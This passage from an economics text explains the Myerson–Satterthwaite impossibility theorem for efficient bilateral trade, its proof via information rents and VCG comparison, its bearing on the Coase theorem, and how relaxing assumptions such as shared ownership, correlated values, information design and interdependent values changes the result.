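whether or not they trade. If $b = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, the buyer pays 0.8 and gains nothing. If $b = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$, he pays 0.34 and doesn't get the object.

A buyer with value $b$ gets the object with probability $b$, so it is worth $b^2$ to him on average. The seller's term in the payment averages 1/3. His expected utility is

$$b^2 - \frac{b^2}{2} - \frac13 = \frac{b^2}{2} - \frac13 .$$

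The seller expects to receive $1/6 + (1-s^2)/2$ and to give up an object worth $s$ with probability $1 - s$, so her expected gain is

$$\frac16 + \frac{1-s^2}{2} - s(1-s) = \frac{s^2}{2} - s + \frac23 .$$

A buyer with value 0 expects to lose 1/3, and any buyer with a value below about 0.82 expects to lose something. Even the worst-off seller, whose value is 1, expects to gain 1/6. The designer could make the seller hand over a fixed sum, which would not affect anyone's incentives. But she would refuse to take part at a value of 1 if the sum were more than 1/6, and with a transfer of 1/6 the buyer with value 0 still expects to lose 1/6. The two worst-off traders' expected gains always add up to

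$$-\frac13 + \frac16 = -\frac16 ,$$

so at least one of them refuses. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other efficient and balanced mechanism avoids this shortfall.

The mechanism works better if the traders sign up before they learn their values. With a fixed transfer of 1/4 from the seller to the buyer, each expects to gain 1/12, half the average gain from trade. Business partners could write the rules into a contract when they found their firm, before they know who will value it more. But some would want to leave once they learned their values, so the contract would have to be binding.

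### Do the agents share the same beliefs?

The mechanism also needs the designer and all the agents to have the same beliefs about everyone's types, which Guo calls "somewhat unreasonable". Suppose the designer thinks the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the buyer knows that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. A buyer with value 0.3 expects to gain 0.135 if he is honest and 0.175 if he reports 0.5, before subtracting the part of the payment that he cannot affect. He therefore overstates his value, and if the seller's value is 0.4, the buyer gets the object even though the seller values it more.

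The designer might try to learn the right probabilities by running the mechanism many times, but Cavallo points out that agents may then misreport to influence the designer's estimates and their own later payments. Requiring a mechanism that makes honesty the best choice whatever the agents believe would not help either. An agent could be certain of exactly what the others will report, so honesty would have to be the best choice against every possible set of reports. The mechanism would then be strategy-proof, and Green and Laffont's theorem would apply again.

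One reply is that small errors about beliefs create only small incentives to misreport. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.91, instead of 0 and 1. A buyer with value 0.8 then does best by reporting 0.88, but this gains him only about 0.003. *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schummer 1999) proposes a compromise between dominant strategies and Bayesian equilibrium based on a similar idea, that agents with little to gain from manipulation will not bother with it. Wrong beliefs also cannot unbalance the budget, because the payments sum to zero whatever anyone reports.

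The objection is much weaker against impossibility theorems, because if no mechanism can achieve a goal even when beliefs are shared and correct, no strategy-proof mechanism can achieve it either.

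## Why can a buyer and a seller not always trade efficiently?

Redesigning the expected-externality mechanism would not remove its shortfall of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when either trader might value the object more, no efficient mechanism can make both willing to take part without outside money.

### The theorem

A seller owns one indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer. The theorem makes these assumptions:

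- Both traders have quasi-linear utility and are risk-neutral, so each cares only about its average gain in money.
- The seller's value $s$ lies between $\underline{s}$ and $\bar{s}$, and the buyer's value $b$ lies between $\underline{b}$ and $\bar{b}$. Each trader knows only its own value.
- The two values are independent, so a trader's own value gives no clue to the other's. Both traders know how likely each value is.
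- Within each interval the probability density is continuous and positive, which leaves no gaps between possible values.
- The intervals overlap by more than a single point, so trade is worthwhile for some pairs of values and not for others.

Under these conditions, no mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible and interim individually rational can be ex post efficient without money from outside.

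### How much each trader must gain

The original proof works out how much each trader must expect to gain in order to report truthfully, and compares the total with the expected gains from trade. Let $X_B(b)$ be the probability that a buyer who reports $b$ gets the object, averaged over the seller's possible values, and let $U_B(b)$ be his expected gain if $b$ is his true value.

If a buyer with value $b$ reports $b'$ instead, he faces the same chances and the same payments as an honest buyer with value $b'$. The only difference is that the object is worth $b - b'$ more to him. Honesty is therefore best only if

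$$U_B(b) \;\ge\; U_B(b') + (b - b')\,X_B(b') .$$

The buyer with value $b'$ must not gain by reporting $b$ either, which gives the same inequality with $b$ and $b'$ swapped. If $b$ is the larger value, the two inequalities combine into

$$X_B(b') \;\le\; \frac{U_B(b) - U_B(b')}{b - b'} \;\le\; X_B(b) .$$

So a buyer who values the object more must be at least as likely to get it. And as $b'$ approaches $b$, the inequalities force the buyer's expected gain to rise with his value at a rate equal to his probability of trading:

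$$U_B(b) = U_B(\underline{b}) + \int_{\underline{b}}^{b} X_B(t)\,dt .$$

With a fixed price of 0.5 and a seller whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the buyer trades half the time if his value is at least 0.5 and never otherwise. By the formula, a buyer with value 0.8 must gain 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average. This matches his actual gain, since he gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 each time he trades.

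The formula contains no prices. Once the designer has decided when trade takes place, the payments can only raise or lower every buyer's expected gain by the same amount. Economists call the integral the buyer's information rent, because he earns it only as long as his value is private. The seller earns one too. If $X_S(s)$ is the probability that she sells, which cannot rise with her value, then

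$$U_S(s) = U_S(\bar{s}) + \int_{s}^{\bar{s}} X_S(t)\,dt .$$

### The budget

Without outside money, the seller receives what the buyer pays, so the traders' expected gains must add up to the average gain from trade, $\mathbb{E}[(b-s)\,x(s,b)]$, where $x(s,b)$ is the probability of trade when the seller's value is $s$ and the buyer's is $b$.

Let $F_S(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most $t$. Every buyer with a value above $t$ collects the part of the rent that arises at $t$, and such buyers make up a share $1 - F_B(t)$ of the total. The buyer's average rent is therefore $\int (1-F_B(t))\,X_B(t)\,dt$. In the same way, the seller's is $\int F_S(t)\,X_S(t)\,dt$. Subtracting both from the average gain from trade leaves what the two most reluctant traders can expect, the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest:

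$$U_B(\underline{b}) + U_S(\bar{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[(b-s)\,x(s,b)\big] - \int (1-F_B(t))\,X_B(t)\,dt - \int F_S(t)\,X_S(t)\,dt .$$

If nobody expects to lose, the right-hand side cannot be negative. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the densities $f_S$ and $f_B$ to write this condition as a single average. Let

$$\sigma(s) = s + \frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(b) = b - \frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)} .$$

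The condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\beta(b) - \sigma(s)\big)\,x(s,b)\big] \ge 0 .$$

They also prove the converse. If a trading rule satisfies this inequality, and the probabilities of trade rise with the buyer's value and fall with the seller's, then some set of payments makes honest reporting best for both traders and keeps both willing to take part.

When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the two fractions are $s$ and $1-b$, and $\beta(b) - \sigma(s)$ becomes $2(b - s - \tfrac12)$. So among the pairs that trade, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average. Efficient trade fails this condition because it includes every pair with $b > s$, and their average difference is only 1/3. The fixed price of 0.5 and the midway-price equilibrium, where trade requires a difference of at least 1/4, both meet the condition exactly, with an average difference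 of 1/2.

### The smallest subsidy

Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value $t$ trades whenever the seller's value is lower, so $X_B(t) = F_S(t)$. A seller with value $t$ trades whenever the buyer's value is higher, so $X_S(t) = 1 - F_B(t)$. Both rents are integrals of the same product, $(1-F_B(t))\,F_S(t)$, which is the probability that both traders would accept a fixed price of $t$.

The average gain from trade is also an integral of this product, because $b - s$ measures the range of prices that would suit both. If the two intervals are identical, the gain from trade equals one rent, but the mechanism has to pay two. If the intervals differ, the rents count each price in the overlap twice and every other price once. In every case the shortfall is

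$$U_B(\underline{b}) + U_S(\bar{s}) = -\int_{\underline{b}}^{\bar{s}} (1-F_B(t))\,F_S(t)\,dt .$$

The product is positive throughout the overlap, so at least one of the two most reluctant traders expects to lose. This completes the proof.

The integral is also the smallest average subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. An outsider cannot reduce it by paying different amounts for different reports, because the rents depend only on when trade takes place. For uniform values between 0 and 1, the subsidy is

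$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,t\,dt = \frac16 ,$$

the same as the average gain from trade. The outsider would have to put in as much as trade creates.

The subsidy is a smaller share of the gains from trade when the intervals overlap less. In the table, the seller's value stays uniform between 0 and 1 while the buyer's interval moves upwards.

| Buyer's value, uniform between | Average gain from trade | Smallest subsidy | Subsidy as a share of the gain |
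|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 52% |
| 0.9 and 1.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, every seller and every buyer would accept a fixed price of 1. The theorem applies to both the first and third rows, but the problem is much smaller in the third.

### Why the rents exceed the gains

If the buyer's value rises by 0.01, the total gain from trade also rises by 0.01 whenever trade takes place. Under the formula for the buyer's rent, his own gain must rise by the same amount, so he must keep the whole increase. The same is true of the seller when her value falls. In effect, the mechanism must give each of them the full gain from trade.

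The mechanism cannot leave the buyer a smaller rent, because he would then understate his value slightly, and under an efficient rule this loses him only trades worth almost nothing. If the mechanism gives up some worthwhile trades, understating loses him more, and the rents fall. This is why the midway-price equilibrium can run without a subsidy.

If the buyer knew the seller's value, only the buyer would need a rent. The price could equal the seller's value, so the buyer would keep the whole gain and trade would be efficient.

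### The comparison with VCG

A later proof reaches the same result with hardly any calculation. Since the rents depend only on when trade happens, any two incentive compatible mechanisms that make the same decisions give each agent the same expected gain, apart from a constant. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove this for any number of agents and decisions if the possible types form a convex set. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, shows that every efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism gives agents who know their own types the same expected gains as some Groves mechanism. We can therefore find out whether any such mechanism can meet a further goal by examining only Groves mechanisms.

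One Groves mechanism gives each agent's most reluctant type exactly what it could get by staying away. Any other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation must give that type at least as much, and therefore must give every other type at least as much too, so it cannot collect more from anyone on average. If this Groves mechanism runs a deficit on average, so does every efficient mechanism with voluntary participation.

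When both traders' values lie between 0 and 1, this mechanism is VCG. If they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value $s$, the seller receives the buyer's value $b$, and the deficit is $b - s$. No efficient mechanism has a smaller average deficit, which proves the theorem.

If the intervals differ, the mechanism can collect a little more. Suppose the seller's value lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 0.5 and 1.5. A buyer with value 1.2 facing a seller with value 0.2 pays 0.5 instead of 0.2, because even a buyer with the lowest possible value would have paid 0.5. The seller receives 1 instead of 1.2, because even a seller with the highest possible value would have accepted 1. The subsidy falls from 1 to 0.5.

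The mechanism based on the most reluctant types is strategy-proof. Requiring only that honesty be best on average therefore does not reduce the average subsidy, though it does allow the payments to balance exactly in every case.

Krishna and Perry also prove the converse. If this mechanism breaks even or runs a surplus on average, some efficient mechanism balances its budget exactly and keeps everyone willing to take part. That mechanism is the expected-externality mechanism with fixed transfers added among the agents. For example, a company may want to divide scarce equipment among divisions that have no prior claim to it. The most reluctant division has no use for the equipment and pays nothing under VCG. VCG never runs a deficit here, so a balanced and efficient mechanism exists.

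The same test gives a negative answer for public projects. Suppose a bridge costs 1 and two residents value it at 0.8 and 0.7. Under VCG, each pays only the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, which is 0.3 for the first resident and 0.2 for the second, so half of the cost remains unpaid. If the bridge's total value may be either above or below its cost, no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can always cover the cost. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite published a result of this kind in 1990. Williams uses the comparison with Groves mechanisms to extend the trading theorem to more than two traders.

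### Every bargaining game

Green and Laffont's theorem on balanced payments covers only strategy-proof mechanisms, so it may not apply to real bargaining, where people rarely have a strategy that is best whatever the other side does. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does apply, because by the revelation principle it covers every equilibrium of every bargaining game with voluntary participation, including sealed offers, rounds of offers and counter-offers, and talks led by a mediator. With uniform values, for example, the buyer's and seller's values must differ by at least 1/2 on average among the pairs that trade, in any equilibrium of any such game.

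In 1979, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had found a similar conflict between efficiency and participation for public goods. Their proof assumed that the efficient decision changes smoothly with the agents' types, so it didn't cover the sale of an indivisible object, where the efficient decision jumps from no trade to trade.

The theorem implies that under any bargaining rules, some pairs of traders will miss a worthwhile deal or make one they shouldn't. It does not imply that most negotiations fail. The theorem assumes that both traders play an equilibrium, whereas two people who told the truth and split the difference would make every worthwhile trade.

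### Coase's claim about bargaining

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who holds which rights, people whose activities harm each other will bargain their way to the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total value. This outcome will be the same whoever holds the rights at the start. George Stigler later called this the Coase theorem.

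Suppose a workshop wants to run its machines at night, and its neighbour wants to sleep. The law gives one of them the right to decide, which is indivisible and can be sold to the other. If their values for the right are private, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and they play the midway-price equilibrium, the right changes hands only when the other party values it at least 1/4 more than its holder does. The values are closer than that 44% of the time, and the right then stays with its original holder, even though the other party values it more in half of those cases. Both parts of Coase's claim fail, because the outcome is sometimes inefficient and it depends on who held the right first.

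Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved a general version of this. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, reports that even the most efficient equilibrium in their model favours the party that holds the right, with too much pollution if polluters hold it and too much clean-up if their victims do. Medema also cites a finding by Schmitz that bargaining with private information can be efficient when the law has not yet assigned the right to anyone, although Coase had thought a clear assignment was essential.

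Farrell (1987) had already argued in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that private information is a reason not to leave such disputes to private bargaining. A government could get an efficient outcome by imposing the expected-externality mechanism. Some people would be worse off than with no deal, but a government, unlike a trader, can make them take part.

### The Coasean reply

Coase's defenders usually answer that private information is itself a transaction cost, a cost of making and enforcing deals. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991) lists several such costs, including those of discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts and settling disputes. On the broadest definition, a world without transaction costs is one where everybody knows everything about everybody else. The seller and the buyer would then know each other's values, there would be no rents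 to pay, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would not apply. Medema states a version of the Coase theorem that is valid on this definition if agents are rational. Its claim that the initial assignment of rights makes no difference also requires that there be no income effects and no limits on what people can afford.

Critics object that this makes the Coase theorem a tautology, since "transaction costs" then means whatever prevents an efficient bargain. Medema answers that every provable theorem is a tautology, and that this one is useful as a benchmark, although no real policy problem meets its assumptions. Coase called the theorem a "stepping stone" to studying economies with transaction costs.

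This reply preserves the theorem but not the practical claim that many people have drawn from it. In the Myerson–Satterthwaite model, the traders can meet, talk and sign a contract for free, and the law is clear about who owns the object, yet efficient trade is still impossible. Cheaper communication and clearer property rights, the remedies that follow from a narrower definition of transaction costs, would therefore not solve the problem.

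Another reply treats the cost of information like any other cost. On this view, people bargain until a further deal would cost more than it is worth, so the outcome is always efficient given the obstacles they face. But bargainers may fall short of the best outcome those obstacles allow. As the first section noted, the midway-price game has some equilibria in which nobody ever trades and others that do as well as any mechanism can.

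Coase also doubted that people behave as strategically as the model assumes. According to Medema, he expected them to agree on a reasonable division of the gains rather than risk losing them all. If he was right, private information would do little harm, but the theorem cannot establish whether people actually bargain this way.

Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, defends a modified version of Coase's position. He attributes the inefficiency to private information combined with market power, and argues that it nearly disappears when there are many people on each side. In his example, beekeepers' bees pollinate nearby apple orchards. Each beekeeper's cost of keeping one more bee is uniform between 1 and 3, and the growers' benefits also vary and are private. With many beekeepers and growers, a single price of about 1.54 almost exactly balances supply and demand. Nobody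 can noticeably change this price by misreporting, so the outcome is nearly efficient.

This works without any government if the beekeepers can control which orchards their bees visit. If they cannot, a grower can enjoy the pollination without paying for it, so Maskin would have the government charge growers who stay out of the agreement the same fee as those who sign it. He must also assume that a large group would choose the agreement with the highest total value. His argument is of little use to the workshop and its neighbour, who have nobody else to deal with.

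The dispute matters for how governments sell public assets. Coase first developed his claim in a 1959 article on radio frequencies, where he argued that if people could own and trade frequencies, those who valued them most would end up with them. Krishna and Perry argue that when the United States later sold spectrum licences, it still mattered who got them first, even though buyers could resell them, because resale of such large assets would probably mean bargaining between a few firms with private information. Krishna and Perry conclude that the government cannot rely on resale to correct a bad first allocation and should aim for an efficient one from the start.

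## Which assumptions does the buyer–seller theorem need?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem has many assumptions, and a deal between two owners of spectrum licences may not meet all of them. If both traders still have quasi-linear utility but one of the other assumptions fails, efficient trade becomes possible in some cases, usually with some drawback, and in one case it becomes even harder.

### Gaps between the possible values

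Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each trader has only two possible values. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and all four pairs are equally likely. Trade is efficient only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade in exactly that case. The buyer with value 3 earns no rent for his private information, because he could only imitate a buyer with value 0, who never trades.

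Gaps between possible values do not always make efficient trade possible. Suppose the seller's value is 0 or 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.1 or 1, with each value equally likely, so that three of the four pairs should trade. A buyer with value 0.1 then trades half the time. A buyer with value 1 could gain at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 by imitating that buyer, and so must gain at least as much by reporting truthfully. The same is true of a seller with value 0. Half of all buyers and half of all sellers are in this position, so these required gains, or rents, average at least 0.45 per pair, but the gains from trade average only 0.3. If the buyer's lower value is instead 0.4 and the seller's higher value is 0.6, the required rents fall to 0.3 and the gains from trade rise to 0.45, which makes efficient trade possible.

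Myerson and Satterthwaite add that spreading even a little probability over the whole of both intervals makes efficiency impossible again. The resulting loss can be small. If 1% of sellers and 1% of buyers in the first example had values spread evenly over their intervals, the price of 2 would still capture about 99.7% of the possible gains. Securing the last 0.3% would take an average subsidy of about 0.5, as much as the whole gain from trade.

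### Shared ownership

The seller in the theorem owns the whole object. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies the case where the two sides own it together, as business partners or divorcing couples do, and one is to buy the other out.

Suppose two partners own shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of a firm, and each partner's value for the whole firm is uniform between 0 and 1. An efficient rule gives the firm to the partner who values it more, so a partner with value $v$ gets it with probability $v$. Let $U_i(v)$ be what partner $i$ expects to gain compared with keeping its share. By the argument that gave the buyer's rent, $U_i$ must change with $v$ at the rate $v - r_i$, so

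$$U_i(v) = U_i(r_i) + \frac{(v-r_i)^2}{2} .$$

The most reluctant partner is therefore the one with $v = r_i$. It expects to buy as much as it sells, so it has nothing to gain from overstating or understating its value. In ordinary trade the seller has $r = 1$ and the buyer has $r = 0$, so the most reluctant seller has $v = 1$ and the most reluctant buyer has $v = 0$.

Averaged over $v$, the last term is $(\tfrac13 - r_i + r_i^2)/2$. Because the shares add up to 1, the two partners' terms sum to $(r_1^2 + r_2^2 - \tfrac13)/2$. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the existing shares are worth 1/2 on average, so the gains from dissolving the firm average 1/6. Subtracting the rents from the gains leaves

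$$U_1(r_1) + U_2(r_2) = \frac16 - \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - \frac13}{2} = \frac13 - \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2}{2} .$$

Both partners are willing to take part only if this is not negative, which means that

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 \le \frac23 .$$

The larger share can therefore be at most about 0.79 and the smaller at least about 0.21. Cramton and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient. With a sole owner, the sum is −1/6, which is the shortfall found in the previous section.

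Equal partners can use the midway price, with each bidding for the firm and the higher bidder buying the other's half at the average of the two bids. In equilibrium a partner with value $v$ bids $\tfrac16 + \tfrac23 v$. Partners with high values will probably buy, so they bid below their values, while those with low values will probably sell and bid above theirs. Both follow the same formula, so the one who values the firm more always wins. A seller and a buyer follow different formulas, which is why they miss some worthwhile trades.

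Partners with unequal shares need an extra payment, since the auction ignores the shares. In the bidding game that Cramton and colleagues propose, a partner with a 75% share first receives 0.125 from the other. Both partners then bid, and the winner pays the loser the difference between the bids. The right first payment depends on the probability distribution of the partners' values, so the designer has to know that distribution.

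With $n$ partners and uniform values, the condition becomes $\sum_i r_i^{\,n/(n-1)} \le n/(n+1)$. It excludes 42% of the ways to divide a firm between two partners, 7% with four partners and 1% with six. But a sole owner can never sell efficiently under these constraints, no matter how many buyers there are.

That last result is relevant to spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, once proposed to allocate cellular licences by lottery, which would have made the winner a sole owner. Before the draw, however, each of the $n$ applicants in effect owned a $1/n$ share. Cramton and colleagues argue that the applicants should have joined forces, won the licence with certainty and then used the bidding game to allocate it among themselves.

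### Bargaining power

The condition on shares guarantees that an efficient rule exists, but a partner who can set the terms may prefer a different rule. Many partnership contracts let one partner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. With equal shares and uniform values, a partner with value $v$ does best to name $(v + \tfrac12)/2$. A partner with value 0.8 names 0.65, and if the other partner's value is 0.7, the other buys the firm even though the first values it more.

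In *Bargaining among partners*, Loertscher and Marx (2024) represent bargaining power as the weight the mechanism gives to each side's gains. They find that when the two sides' ranges of values overlap, efficiency requires equal weights but not equal shares.

Bargaining power can matter even when everyone knows that trade is worthwhile. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 1 and 2, so that a fixed price of 1 is efficient. A seller with value 0.2 who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer does best by asking 1.1, and loses the sale if the buyer's value is lower. If the buyer's range is 2 to 3 instead, no seller gains by asking more than 2, and every buyer accepts. Loertscher and Marx find that the gap between the ranges must be this wide for Coase's claim to hold regardless of who owns the object and who has the bargaining power.

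### Two assets

Negotiations often cover more than one asset. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents and two assets, such as two firms and two patents. Each firm privately knows what it would gain from the first patent alone, the second alone, and both together. The patents are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. The table shows when an efficient, balanced and voluntary mechanism can exist.

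| | One firm owns both patents | Each firm owns one patent |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Never | For some distributions of values |
| Substitutes | For some distributions of values | Never |

If the two patents are complements and one firm owns both, splitting the pair is never efficient, so the firms are in effect trading a single object and the original theorem applies. If each firm owns one patent, the gain from combining them can be large enough to cover both firms' rents. This happens when, often enough, one firm values the pair at more than the highest possible sum of the two patents' separate values to their current owners.

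When the patents are substitutes, dividing them between the firms makes efficiency impossible, which reverses the lesson of shared ownership. Each firm is a seller of its own patent and a buyer of the other, and its most reluctant type places the highest possible value on the patent it owns and has no use for the other. When one firm owns both, efficiency is possible only if a second patent can be a burden, for example because of maintenance fees, and the owner can't simply discard it. If the patents are identical, though, a single number describes each firm's type, and efficiency is sometimes possible under divided ownership but never with a sole owner.

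The theorem also assumes that the traders cannot divide the object. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007), McAfee recalls his earlier proof that efficient exchange is sometimes possible when traders can choose the quantity, as when a union and an employer agree on hours of work.

### When one value is a clue to the other

The theorem assumes the buyer's and seller's values are independent. In practice, a trader who values a house highly has some reason to think the other side does too. A designer can exploit this by making traders bet on each other's reports.

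In the example where the seller's value is 0 or 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.1 or 1, efficient trade was impossible because the values were independent. Now suppose that a trader with its higher value correctly believes that the other also has its higher value with probability 2/3, while a trader with its lower value puts that probability at 1/3.

An outsider runs the VCG mechanism and covers its deficit. A buyer with value 1 expects to gain 0.4, and a buyer with value 0.1 expects to gain 0.07. The outsider would like to charge each buyer an entry fee equal to his expected gain, but the buyer with value 1 would then claim a value of 0.1 and save 0.33 on the fee.

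To prevent this, the outsider attaches a bet to the lower fee. Anyone who chooses that fee must also pay 0.67 if the seller reports 0.9, and receives 0.33 if she reports 0. A buyer with value 0.1 thinks that a report of 0 is twice as likely as 0.9, so the bet costs him nothing on average. A buyer with value 1 thinks that 0.9 is twice as likely as 0, so he expects to lose 0.33, which cancels the saving from the lower fee. With independent values, both buyers would have the same beliefs, so no bet could be fair to one and costly to the other.

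The outsider treats the seller the same way. It collects 0.23 from each trader on average, spends 0.23 on the deficit and can return the rest as a fixed sum. Trade is efficient, both sides want to take part, and the outsider does not lose money on average.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed when an auctioneer can use such bets to take the bidders' entire surplus. In the Bayesian case, it is enough that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the idea to continuous values, where the designer can make the rents arbitrarily small, and applied it to a buyer and a seller. They concluded that the usual conflict between private information and efficiency is an artefact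 of assuming independence.

Few economists expect such mechanisms to be used, partly because the bets can be so large. If the probabilities in the example are 51% and 49% instead of 2/3 and 1/3, a buyer with value 0.1 must pay about 12.5 when the seller reports 0.9 and receives about 12 when she reports 0, so he risks more than a hundred times what the object is worth to him. If the probabilities are exactly 50%, the bets no longer work.

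People who can't pay such sums, or who dislike risk, will refuse. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Jacques Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. The designer must also know everyone's beliefs precisely, because a small mistake about a probability, multiplied by a stake of 12, can make the bet very unfair.

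The bets also work only if beliefs reveal values, because they separate buyers by their beliefs. Two buyers who value the object differently but have the same beliefs about the seller will choose the same bet. Economists had argued that such cases are exceptional, since almost any correlation among a fixed number of types rules them out. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that this depends on which probability distributions one counts as possible. If any mixture of two possible distributions is also possible, and at least one distribution has beliefs that do not pin down values, then full extraction is possible only in exceptional cases.

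### What the traders and the designer know

Traders earn rents from private information, so those who know less about their own values earn smaller rents. Schottmüller (2023) uses this in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* to increase the gains from trade.

With uniform values between 0 and 1, the best mechanism achieves 84.4% of the possible gains when the traders know their own values exactly. Suppose instead that the buyer learns only whether his value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether hers is below 2/3. A buyer who learns that his value is above 1/3 expects the object to be worth 2/3 to him, and a seller who learns that hers is below 2/3 expects it to be worth 1/3 to her, so both accept a price of 1/2. They trade with probability 4/9 and gain 1/3 on average when they do, which is 88.9% of the possible gains. With four well-chosen signals for each trader, the figure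 rises to 97.5%.

Some of the extra trades lose value, as when a buyer with value 0.4 buys from a seller with value 0.6, but the gains from the good ones outweigh these losses. The traders' signals here are independent. If signals can be correlated, full efficiency is possible, and Schottmüller cites a "shuttle diplomacy" protocol by Piero Gottardi and Claudio Mezzetti that achieves it. A mediator goes back and forth between the traders, and what it tells one about the object depends on the other's earlier responses. Both schemes require that traders start out not knowing their own values and that someone controls what they learn. This might hold when traders rely on an expert appraiser, but not for the owner of a family house, who already knows what it is worth to them.

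Knowing something about the total gain can also help the designer achieve efficiency. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, studies how much the designer must know about it when group decisions must be strategy-proof and leave nobody worse off than under the status quo. Green and Laffont's work implies that efficiency is impossible without such knowledge, even if the mechanism is allowed to keep a surplus.

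If the designer knows that the gain from trade is either zero or between 0.4 and 0.8, it can use the VCG payments and charge each trader an extra 0.4 whenever they trade. If the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.4, and each gains 0.2. The extra charge never exceeds the gain, so honest reporting remains each trader's best strategy and nobody loses. To balance the payments exactly, the designer must know the exact gain whenever there is one. If the gain is either zero or exactly 0.6, an extra charge of 0.3 balances the payments, and with the same values the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.5.

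Nakamura proves that no less precise version of this information would be enough when values can be any numbers. The gain must be known to within a factor of two for two parties, but to within about 1% for a group of 100. This measures how severe the strategy-proof impossibility is, but not how much a designer would need to know to escape the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, where honesty has to be best only on average.

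### When one side knows what the other is getting

So far each trader has known what the object is worth to them, or has at least been the only one with information about that value. Economists call this private values. With interdependent values, one trader's benefit also depends on what another trader knows, and efficient trade can fail even when trading is certain to produce a gain.

George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars made the point famous. Suppose a car of quality $q$ is worth $q$ to its seller and $1.5q$ to a buyer, and only the seller knows $q$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Trade is always efficient. A mechanism that always trades must pay every seller the same amount, because otherwise they would all report whichever quality earned the most. It must pay at least 1 to satisfy the seller of the best car, but the average car is worth only 0.75 to the buyer, who would lose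 at least 0.25 on average by paying that price.

Accepting fewer trades doesn't help here, because each sale of a car of quality $q$ adds $2q$ to what the seller must receive on average, including her rent, while the buyer gains only $1.5q$ from it. Without a subsidy, no mechanism can produce any trade.

Vincent, in *Bargaining With Common Values*, found a similar problem when an uninformed buyer makes offers over time to an informed seller. Agreement often comes only after a long delay, and the two may rationally break off talks even though both know that a deal would benefit them. Shared ownership is also less of a remedy. Moldovanu, in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, surveys partnerships with interdependent values and concludes that unequal information is a major obstacle, whereas with private values the main one is unequal shares.

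In auctions, efficiency can survive if each bidder's information affects its own value more than it affects the others'. This is the single-crossing condition. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 privately observe signals $t_1$ and $t_2$, and their values are

$$v_1 = t_1 + a\,t_2, \qquad v_2 = t_2 + a\,t_1 .$$

If $a$ is less than 1, the bidder with the higher signal has the higher value. The auctioneer can give it the object and charge what the object would be worth to it if its own signal were only as high as the other's. If bidder 1 wins, it pays $(1+a)t_2$ and gains $t_1 - t_2$. Neither bidder can gain by lying if the other is honest, whatever the signals are. (The rule is not strategy-proof in the full sense, because a false report by one bidder can mislead the other about the value of the object.)

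If $a$ is greater than 1, efficiency requires the bidder with the lower signal to win. But a higher signal still makes a bidder want the object more, and no payments can make a bidder accept a lower chance of winning when their signal is higher, so the efficient outcome cannot be achieved.

The single-crossing condition assumes that one number summarizes each agent's information. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficiency usually fails when more than one number is needed. Suppose a firm privately knows a licence's value to itself, $x$, and to its rival, $y$. The efficient decision depends on both numbers, but the firm's own preferences depend only on $x$.

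Suppose a firm values the licence at $x = 5$ and should get it if $y$ is 3 but not if $y$ is 7. The firm will report $y$ truthfully in both cases only if it is indifferent to getting the licence, so the price must be exactly 5. For a firm with $x = 6$, the price would have to be exactly 6. The designer can't meet both requirements, because the price a firm faces cannot depend on its own report. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that with independent information the conflict arises even under Bayesian incentive compatibility, except for special combinations of value functions and probabilities. Their result requires neither participation constraints nor budget balance.

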